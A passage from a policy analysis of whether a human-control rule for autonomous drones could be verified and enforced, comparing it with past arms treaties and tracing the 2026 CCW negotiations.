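Only the Bakhmut disclosure relied on a participant's admission. Russian troops were presumably best placed to collect the remains of those ten drones, but they either did not recognise what had hit them or did not publicise it. At Zaporizhzhia the wreckage fell in a city that Ukraine controlled, some drones failed to explode, and Ukraine had good reason to show them to reporters. It had also found similar wreckage before 6 July, so its experts knew what to look for. Disclosure will probably be slower where drones destroy themselves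 completely or strike where investigators cannot go.

A delay of two years need not make a rule useless. In the repeated game used earlier to estimate how much detection a rule needs, mutual restraint was worth 30 and mutual abandonment 10. Suppose heavy jamming makes abandoning control alone worth 10 a year, and the other side is certain to find out after two years. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worth:

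10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 = 27.1

That is less than 30, so the prospect of discovery still deters cheating. If discovery takes three years, cheating is worth 34.4 and deterrence fails. As in the earlier game, a government that is losing a war would be harder to deter. The calculation also assumes that discovery is certain and that the victim believes the evidence, which the Libyan case gives reason to doubt.

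### Why proof of autonomy is not proof of a breach

Investigators might recover two identical drones running the same software, with logs showing that both chose their own targets. One army had watched a stretch of trench for an hour, seen no civilians, and sent its drone there for ten minutes to attack armoured vehicles. The other had sent its drone over a town for a day. Although both drones had the same capability and used it, only the second army would face a serious allegation of a breach under a rule that lets people exercise control by limiting the mission.

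In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that a commander can meet the law's requirements even when a drone operates offline, by confining it to an area where she expects no civilians and has taken every feasible precaution to keep them out.

To show that control was inadequate, investigators need to know what limits the commander set and why. A recovered processor might contain the programmed route, a time limit and a list of target types, but it will not show whether the commander had looked at recent pictures of the area or knew how often the software made mistakes. Evidence of that is in orders, test reports and people's memories, mostly on the attacker's side.

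Ukraine could argue that people controlled the test near Bakhmut because they chose the area, the moment of launch and the number of drones. There may well have been no civilians on the front line at Chasiv Yar. However, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area, which would include a wounded soldier or one trying to surrender. Nasu warns that an army that uses such a weapon, knowing it cannot spare these people, may in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which the law forbids. Whether that happened depends on what the drones could recognise and what the Ukrainians knew about it, and Kokhanovskyy's published remarks do not establish either.

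Russia could instead argue that the September definition doesn't cover the drone used in Zaporizhzhia, since it excludes weapons whose users choose a specific group of targets. If the operators selected one particular petrol station, they arguably chose such a group, the tanks on that site. Critics could reply that the operators named only a type of object and left the drone to find one. Either way, the more obvious problem is the operators' decision to blow up propane tanks at a city petrol station, which endangers anyone nearby. The danger would have been much the same if a pilot had steered the drone there by video.

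Under the ICRC's two proposals, investigators would still have to prove autonomous use, but they would not have to make the hardest finding. For example, one proposal would permit only targets that are military by nature. Propane tanks at a petrol station are not, so the Zaporizhzhia code would be important evidence.

### Responsibility when nobody was in control

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that a rule about human control leaves an enforcement gap in exactly the cases where control is missing. He is a researcher at the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, and wrote the article just before the November review conference.

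He begins with drones that have lost their link or never had one, where only decisions made before launch can matter for anyone's liability. The operators have trained or programmed the drone to recognise a type of object, but they have not seen the particular object it will hit. He writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He objects that the expert group's September report, which deals with control before and during use, assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. He wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for those companies.

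Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, takes the opposite view, that AI creates no accountability gap. Like the American government, he holds that commanders are already accountable for the weapons they use, and he adds that states must ensure that their forces respect the law. The two writers disagree partly about what accountability means. Nasu explains who is legally responsible, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries about whether anyone could prove responsibility in a particular case. It is hard to establish from a weapon's wreckage that control was inadequate, which supports that worry.

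His evidence is weaker in two places. He writes that on jammed missions no one can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. But investigators at Zaporizhzhia recovered a good deal from an unencrypted computer, though Russia could prevent that next time with encryption. The attack is also a poor example of missing intent, because the operators apparently meant to cause an explosion at a petrol station. A prosecutor could examine that decision without knowing which tank the software selected.

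Putting more responsibility on states would help with the problem of proof. States already owe compensation when their forces violate IHL, but only after someone has established the violation. A treaty could instead hold a state responsible for civilian deaths once investigators had shown that its weapon caused them and had selected its own target, unless the state could show from its orders and logs that it had set adequate limits. This would give armies a reason to keep good records. However, a state might have to pay for a lawful attack because the enemy had bombed its records, and a government could treat compensation as an ordinary cost of using the weapon.

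Investigators would need access and a trusted laboratory for this to work. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) proposes shared incident reporting and an agreed authority for investigations after attacks. That seems a useful addition, because at Zaporizhzhia the attacked country also supplied most of the analysis.

Liability for companies is harder to design. Nvidia made the Molniya's computer for civilian robots and machine vision, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the company does not sell it in Russia, where buyers can get it through resale markets. Holding Nvidia responsible for every use would be unreasonable. It would be more reasonable to hold the developer of the targeting software liable, since it chose what the drone would recognise and could have tested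 how often the software made mistakes. But if that developer works for the Russian army, a Ukrainian family would probably find it very hard to collect damages.

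## How a human-control rule compares with existing arms treaties

Even good evidence of a breach achieves little unless governments care about keeping the rule. Their record with earlier agreements is the best guide to whether they would. States have capped the numbers of some weapons, banned other types outright and made rules about how to fight, and only some of these agreements involved inspectors.

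| Agreement | What it restricts | How a breach shows | Who checks | What a cheater gains | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2010 | Deployed nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Extra warheads on a missile | Each side, with up to 18 inspections a year | Little, unless the excess is large | Limits roughly kept; expired in February 2026 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | Too many at a base or in a region | The parties' own inspectors | A better chance of a surprise attack | Deep cuts; Russia left in 2023 and NATO suspended it |
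| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | Symptoms, chemical traces, hidden stocks | An international inspectorate | Terror, and an edge over unprotected troops | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria broke it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and holding biological weapons | An odd outbreak, or a defector | No inspectorate | A hidden means of mass killing | A huge Soviet breach |
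| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Mines in the ground, and victims | Campaigners, and states reporting on themselves | Cheap defence of a border | Five states left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Blinding-lasers protocol, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | Soldiers with burned retinas | Nobody | Little | No confirmed use in war |
| Submarine protocol, 1936 | Sinking merchant ships before the people aboard are safe | Sunken ships and survivors | Nobody | Concealment, and a chance to starve an enemy | Collapsed in the Second World War |
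| Nuclear statements, 2022 and 2024 | Leaving the decision on nuclear use to a machine | Perhaps not at all before a launch | Nobody | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | No known breach |

### Treaties that count weapons

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors could then arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make ten visits a year to operational bases and eight to sites that held only undeployed equipment.

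Small-scale cheating could escape notice but would have brought very little advantage. Suppose Russia had 300 missiles and secretly put one extra warhead on 30 of them. The extra warheads would equal about 2% of the limit. If the Americans used all ten visits on missiles picked at random, they would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of finding at least one of the 30. An extra warhead on all 300 missiles would put Russia 19% over the limit, but the first visit would expose it.

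An inspector's findings also stayed accurate for a while. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that adding warheads across the American submarine fleet would take many months. Bombers are the exception, since crews could load hundreds of nuclear weapons within days or weeks. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally carried none for inspectors to count. Both sides therefore kept a large capability in reserve throughout the treaty. An army whose drones need only a software update to operate without human control has a similar reserve, but it can activate that reserve overnight without moving anything a satellite could see.

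Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Associated Press (2026) reported when the treaty ended. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, but it still more or less kept to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* cites the US State Department's judgment "with high confidence" that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

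By then some critics already considered the treaty a "zombie", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. That seems too harsh, because both governments had planned their forces around the limits. But these years are poor evidence that a rule can hold when nobody checks compliance, since the United States still monitored Russian missiles with satellites and other intelligence.

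New START ended because of politics more than cheating. Russia had refused to resume inspections unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States did not formally respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no plans for nuclear arms-control talks (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

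The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had a similar end. It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 heavy guns, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, the parties had destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons by the mid-1990s. They also inspected one another thousands of times.

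Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007 because of a dispute about Europe's political order. It resented special limits on where it could station forces inside its own borders, and it wanted an updated treaty because NATO was expanding eastwards. NATO's members refused to ratify the update until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Both sides were below their overall weapons limits. In January 2007, Russia reported 23,266 weapons against a limit of 28,216, and NATO's members reported 61,281 against 101,697, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

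Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe altogether in November 2023, and NATO announced that its members would suspend it. Spain wrote in its notice, held in the Dutch Treaty Database, that Russia's exit "empties the obligations" of a treaty that rests on reciprocity. Nothing has replaced the treaty, and Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, expects that any successor will also have to address uncrewed weapons.

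Both treaties had clear limits and frequent inspections, but neither lasted after the governments stopped wanting to cooperate. A human-control rule would need the consent of many of the same governments.

### Bans on whole types of weapon

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but left states free to make and store it, and many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used it first. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and holding it, and set up an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which visits chemical factories as well as military sites. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

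Undeclared stocks are harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the chemicals it declared. The inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on opposition-held towns in 2017 and 2018. Inspections had not prevented the attacks, and chlorine is especially hard to control because water-treatment plants need it. Investigators could at least find traces of the chemicals and identify who was responsible, whereas a crater is much weaker evidence of whether someone approved a drone's target.

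The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so its compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. The Soviet Union signed and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, a government that complied with the treaty had no good way to prove it.

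An anti-personnel mine kills without anyone choosing the victim, so the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a close precedent for the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty has no permanent inspection body. Member states report on their own compliance, and campaigners collect evidence for a yearly report, Landmine Monitor.

The treaty seems to have influenced even some governments that stayed out. The United States never joined, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. Yet *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that after the 1990s it used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, which are also outside the treaty.

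In 2025 five members of the Ottawa Treaty decided they might need mines against Russia, which borders all of them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last being Poland's on 20 February 2026, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records. Abramson describes these as the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to make new mines.

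Withdrawal was harder for Ukraine because the treaty does not let a member complete its withdrawal while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. They replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", a phrase that negotiators took from the chemical weapons treaty, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). UN News (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently by drone, though the extent is unclear.

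Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use and production. The total is easy to overinterpret, however, because half of the casualties were in two countries. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, where the increase came from civilians returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

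The withdrawals are better evidence of how the ban works. Five governments kept it while they felt safe and left when they expected to have to defend their borders. Leaving openly was much better than cheating in secret because it gave their neighbours six months' warning, but a ban protects few people during a war if members leave before the war starts.

### Rules about how to fight

In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed not to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol does not forbid states to make or keep such lasers, so it is closer to a rule of conduct than the mine ban is. It also lets armies use lasers to measure distances or disable sensors, even if the beam happens to damage someone's eyes.

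Some armies had been interested in blinding lasers. The United States cancelled a laser for infantry in the month negotiators finished work on the ban, and a Chinese company had been advertising a portable model at arms fairs. Since then nobody has confirmed that any state has used one in war. Doctors could recognise the injuries, so heavy use would be hard to hide. But armies also lose little by giving up the weapon, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead.

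The 1936 submarine protocol greatly restricted navies by requiring submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine captain could not sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Germany joined within weeks, and dozens of states had accepted the rule by 1939.

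A submarine's main protection is concealment. To obey the protocol, the captain had to surface, signal the other ship and wait, perhaps for an hour, in a thin-hulled boat with no room for prisoners. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. These were reasonable ways to protect sailors, but they made it more dangerous for a submarine captain to give warning. They also blurred the difference between merchant ships and warships, on which the rule depended.

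Italy, which had signed the protocol, broke it in 1937, when its submarines sank merchant ships in the Mediterranean without warning during the Spanish Civil War. The first violation of the Second World War came on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany denied responsibility, its newspapers accused Winston Churchill of sinking the ship, and its navy replaced a page in U-30's log with a false one. The falsification became public at the Nuremberg trials, more than six years later.

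Other navies soon abandoned the rule too, although it remained law throughout. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the protocol. They did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and American navies had acted in much the same way.

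### Promises about nuclear decisions

The promises closest in wording to a human-control rule concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

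The 2022 wording is stronger because it includes the information that reaches a leader. A president with ten minutes to answer a software-generated warning would satisfy the 2024 wording, but might be in much the same position as an officer who approves a list of targets. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. His control was meaningful because he had a reason, independent of the system, to doubt its warning.

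A nuclear government gives up little by promising to keep humans in control of launches, since few leaders want software to make that decision. The main reason to automate is the fear that an enemy will kill the leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation in that case, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to act. A rival cannot check how such a system works, and a breach of the promise might go unnoticed until a launch.

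The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 gives some idea of how far such statements constrain states. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that five nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. It has not used nuclear weapons, so it has not broken the vow, but the vow did not stop it from making threats.

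The nuclear promises are poor evidence about drones. A head of state decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and no government has used them since 1945. In a drone war, junior soldiers make thousands of decisions a day, and an army benefits each time it automates one.

### What helped agreements to last

A clear rule helps because it gives governments less room to make excuses. A total ban on gas is easy to understand, whereas a rule allowing a little gas in some places would immediately start arguments about how much and where. The submarine protocol also set a clear rule, but it became less clear once merchant ships carried guns.

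Treaties also hold up better when violations are easy to see, but visibility is not enough. A missing ship with survivors in lifeboats is very hard to overlook, yet the submarine protocol failed within months of the outbreak of war in 1939. New START's limits were closely monitored and held up much better, because the two sides had similar arsenals and each could match an increase by the other.

That kind of reciprocity also best explains the mixed record of the 1925 gas protocol. Germany entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and soon had nerve agents that its enemies lacked. It did not use either on the battlefield in any major way, and fear of gas attacks on German cities was an important reason. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, all against opponents with little or no ability to retaliate with gas.

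Reciprocity works best when both sides would suffer about equally if the rule collapsed. Britain, for example, depended on imported food and fuel, so Germany had far more to gain from sinking merchant ships than Britain had. The threat that Britain would sink German merchant ships in return did little to deter Germany.

Low military value seems to be the strongest predictor of whether an arms treaty holds. The laser protocol has held without verification, and five European states kept the mine ban until they thought mines might matter. When a weapon is valuable, a treaty seems to hold only if breaches are visible and reciprocity is fairly even. New START met both conditions for most of its life, the submarine protocol met only the first, and the Biological Weapons Convention met neither where the Soviet Union was concerned.

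Eight cases cannot prove much, and some of them fit more than one explanation. German gas policy, for instance, also reflected the army's doubts about whether gas would help a fast-moving offensive. The two numerical treaties scored well on most of these features and ended anyway, which is a reason not to rely on any such list.

### Whether norms can hold without checks

Supporters of a human-control rule can fairly say that verification is not always necessary. Many arms agreements have no oversight, and some of these, such as the ban on blinding lasers, have lasted for decades.

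The trouble with this argument is that states find it easiest to ban weapons they don't much want. Suppose they agree on ten bans without inspectors. Eight cover weapons that few armies want, and all eight hold. The other two cover weapons that armies want badly, and each has a 25% chance of holding. On average, 8.5 of the ten bans hold, but that 85% success rate is a poor guide to a new ban on a weapon that armies want badly, which would still have only a 25% chance.

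The useful cases are therefore those where a government wanted the weapon, could have used it and held back. Germany's restraint with gas is the best of these, and it depended on the threat of retaliation. American restraint with mines is weaker evidence, because the United States has mostly fought far from home against enemies who posed no threat of invasion. The Soviet biological programme and the submarine war are clear failures.

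However, a ban can itself keep demand low. If an army never forms units to use a weapon, trains nobody on it and buys none from industry, few people inside the army will argue for it later. Negotiators banned blinding lasers before armies had invested much in them, so the ban may explain some of today's lack of interest. This is a good argument for banning a weapon early, but it is weaker for autonomous weapons than it was in 2013, because a Ukrainian company says it has tested them in battle and Ukrainian investigators have found them among Russian wreckage.

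States can follow an unverified norm even when they are tempted to break it, but the clearest example involved a weapon whose use the victim would notice at once and could retaliate against with the same weapon. Victims would not immediately notice a breach of a human-control rule.

### Where human control stands

| Rule | Clear line | Low military value | Visible breaches | Even reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
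| New START | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Blinding-lasers protocol | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes | For most members, until 2022 | Usually | Weak, since Russia never joined |
| Submarine protocol | Until merchant ships carried guns | No | Yes | No |
| Human control through mission limits | Only with agreed figures | No | Seldom | Uncertain |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Fairly | No | Sometimes | Uncertain |

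States could draw a clear line by agreeing on a maximum search area and time for drones, but the September 2026 report calls only for "appropriate" limits. Autonomy has high military value for any army that faces jamming or is short of pilots. Breaches are hard to detect because investigators need evidence of the commander's orders and knowledge as well as the wreckage.

Reciprocity is the most hopeful of the four. A rule of conduct lets armies keep their weapons, so they can answer a breach in kind, as armies with gas could under the 1925 protocol. With drones, this might take only a software update. The threat of retaliation would deter a rival that also expected to be worse off if both sides dropped the rule, but not one with plenty of drones and too few pilots, which might gain more than its enemy, as Germany did from unrestricted submarine warfare. The ease of retaliation is also a drawback,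 because a government persuaded by one ambiguous wreck that the other side had cheated could abandon the rule the same night.

Of the four, the submarine protocol most resembles a general rule of human control. Both concern how armed forces use a weapon that they already own and will not give up, and both require human care when taking care is dangerous. A submarine that gave warning lost its concealment, and keeping a pilot in charge can reduce a drone's range or make its attack fail. Enemy defences add to the difficulty. Armed merchant ships made it more dangerous for a submarine to give warning, and jamming makes it harder to keep a pilot in control of a drone. A commander accused of breaking either rule can also say, as U-30's captain did, that he made an honest mistake about the target.

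A human-control rule would be easier to follow than the 1936 submarine protocol. The protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. Submarines could hardly ever do this without endangering themselves, since a small crew could not take a liner's passengers aboard. By contrast, a pilot can fly a drone by fibre-optic cable or lock onto a target before the signal fails, and a commander can set a time limit on a search at little risk to her own troops. Drafters would repeat the mistake of 1936 if they required a person to approve every shot from a ship's defensive gun. They can avoid it by demanding only what a competent unit can do under fire, though such a rule will also permit much that campaigners dislike.

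The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more like the Mine Ban Treaty. It could attract many members and might restrain some governments that never joined. Judging by the mine ban's record, the states most likely to stay out or leave are those fighting or expecting to fight a large land war.

Modern records could also give a human-control rule a way to detect altered logs, which the submarine protocol lacked. If U-30 had been able to deposit a hash of its log on the night it sank the *Athenia*, anyone who later checked the log against the hash would have known that someone had changed it. But the submarine would have had to send the hash by radio, which might have revealed its position to the Royal Navy.

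## Choosing the legal form: treaty, declaration, national policy or contract

Governments can promise human control in a treaty, a declaration, an order to their own forces or a contract with a software company. The wording could be the same in each, but the form determines whom the promise binds, who can drop it without anyone else's consent, and what happens after a breach.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who can change it alone | What follows a breach |
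|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | States that accept it | Nobody, though a state can leave with a year's notice, or at the end of a war it is then fighting | Protests and consultations |
| Treaty outside the CCW | States that join it | Nobody, though states can usually leave | Whatever the negotiators agree |
| General Assembly resolution | Nobody | No single state | Criticism |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | Each government, for itself | Criticism |
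| National policy | A government's own officials and forces | That government | Discipline or a halted programme, if superiors want it |
| Supplier contract | The supplier and its customer | Neither, though either can let it lapse | Suspended service or a lawsuit |

### A protocol to the CCW

The CCW has five protocols, and most supporters of a treaty wanted the November review conference to start work on a sixth. The CCW is attractive because Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A protocol they accepted would cover many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, but each of them can block it.

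The last day of the expert group's September session showed how much that power matters. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft, with the cameras off and campaigners out of the room, according to IANS. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

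When time ran short, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

The last-day cuts made the campaigners' best statistic harder to interpret. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 governments that backed negotiations based on the expert group's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Of the 76, 46 had given their support by the end of 2025, 26 joined in March 2026 and four joined in the last session. But they had endorsed the drafts that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the Americans and Russians revised the text.

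Many states still wanted to go ahead with negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of the following week's preparatory meeting, Ireland, Norway, Brazil and Cuba each listed what the adopted text lacked and then called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC's delegate, tired of proposals to extend the old mandate, told the meeting that the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

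The positions that governments took into the November conference were far apart:

| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, and several more years of technical work in specialist subgroups |
| Russia | No new restrictions, and an expert group that remains a forum for discussion |
| China | Further rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everybody accepts |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that preserves the September consensus |
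| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol immediately |
| The group of 76 | Negotiations on an instrument, based on the expert group's text |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban and give up almost nothing. Britain's position is also vague. It praised the September report warmly but did not tell the preparatory meeting whether it wanted binding rules. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* complains that Britain had also stayed out of a 2025 joint statement in which 42 countries declared an earlier draft ready for negotiation. The article correctly predicted that Russia, the United States or others might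 insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

### Five days in November

The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about the rights of observers, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) says disrupted the first day. In a video message, António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold followed what happened to that proposal:

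| When | What delegates were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption |
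| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins with almost the same words. According to Løvold, delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, he could not have accepted any draft that night that kept the word "negotiate".

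The earlier changes probably mattered more than the last one, which attracted the most attention. By two in the morning the supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol" and the presumption that there would be one. They made these concessions to get Russia and the United States to agree, and Russia then asked for more. A mandate to "negotiate" an instrument of unknown legal force would have been only slightly better than the one they got.

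Still, the new mandate goes further than its predecessors. In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", according to Jurist.

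The group will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the parties decide by consensus, Russia or the United States could spend two years improving the text and then refuse to make it binding. Other governments therefore have to decide how much to concede on the content to get a binding agreement, knowing that they may never get one.

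Article 8 of the convention allows negotiations to start without Russia's consent. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference to consider it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) raised this option in August in case the consensus route failed, and Panama mentioned it at the preparatory meeting. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, so the 70 that support negotiations would be enough unless more than five of them declined to take part.

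Some might well decline. France, for example, told the preparatory meeting that it would accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to work on one that could command consensus. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as they adopted the convention, which was by consensus in 1980. A majority could open the conference, but Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto over the result.

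### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that have lost patience with the CCW can negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December.

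Under those rules no single state could weaken the text. In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left after the other governments refused. In Geneva in 2026, by contrast, the United States and Russia got most of the deletions they wanted because the other states needed their agreement.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to work outside the CCW. He writes for a publication of Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, and clearly favours a treaty. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an undated essay in the same newsletter, had argued that the CCW could not produce any agreement under its consensus rules. The September report shows that this claim was slightly too strong, since the CCW did produce an agreement, though a thin one. Stop Killer Robots had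 urged governments to begin immediately "with all those who are willing to do so".

The objection to a treaty among willing states is that it may leave out the states that matter most. Singapore's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned against moving the talks because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India made similar arguments. Russia, which has a veto in the current forum, called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

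A rough calculation helps show when the objection is right. Suppose every state accepts a weak text, and armies therefore give up 5% of the autonomous attacks that a good rule would forbid. Now suppose instead that a smaller group adopts a strict treaty, and its members give up 60% of their own such attacks while other states carry on as before. The strict treaty prevents more attacks only if its members would otherwise have carried out more than about 8% (5/60) of the total.

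Today they might not reach 8%. The best-supported reports of autonomous attacks concern Russia and Ukraine, and Russia would certainly stay out. That could change if dozens of armies acquire the weapons, because an existing treaty would then cover more of the world's use. The treaty would also do more good than calculated if it influenced states outside it, as the mine ban seems to have influenced the United States. But several states that border Russia have just left the mine ban, and they are unlikely to want another treaty that binds them but not Russia.

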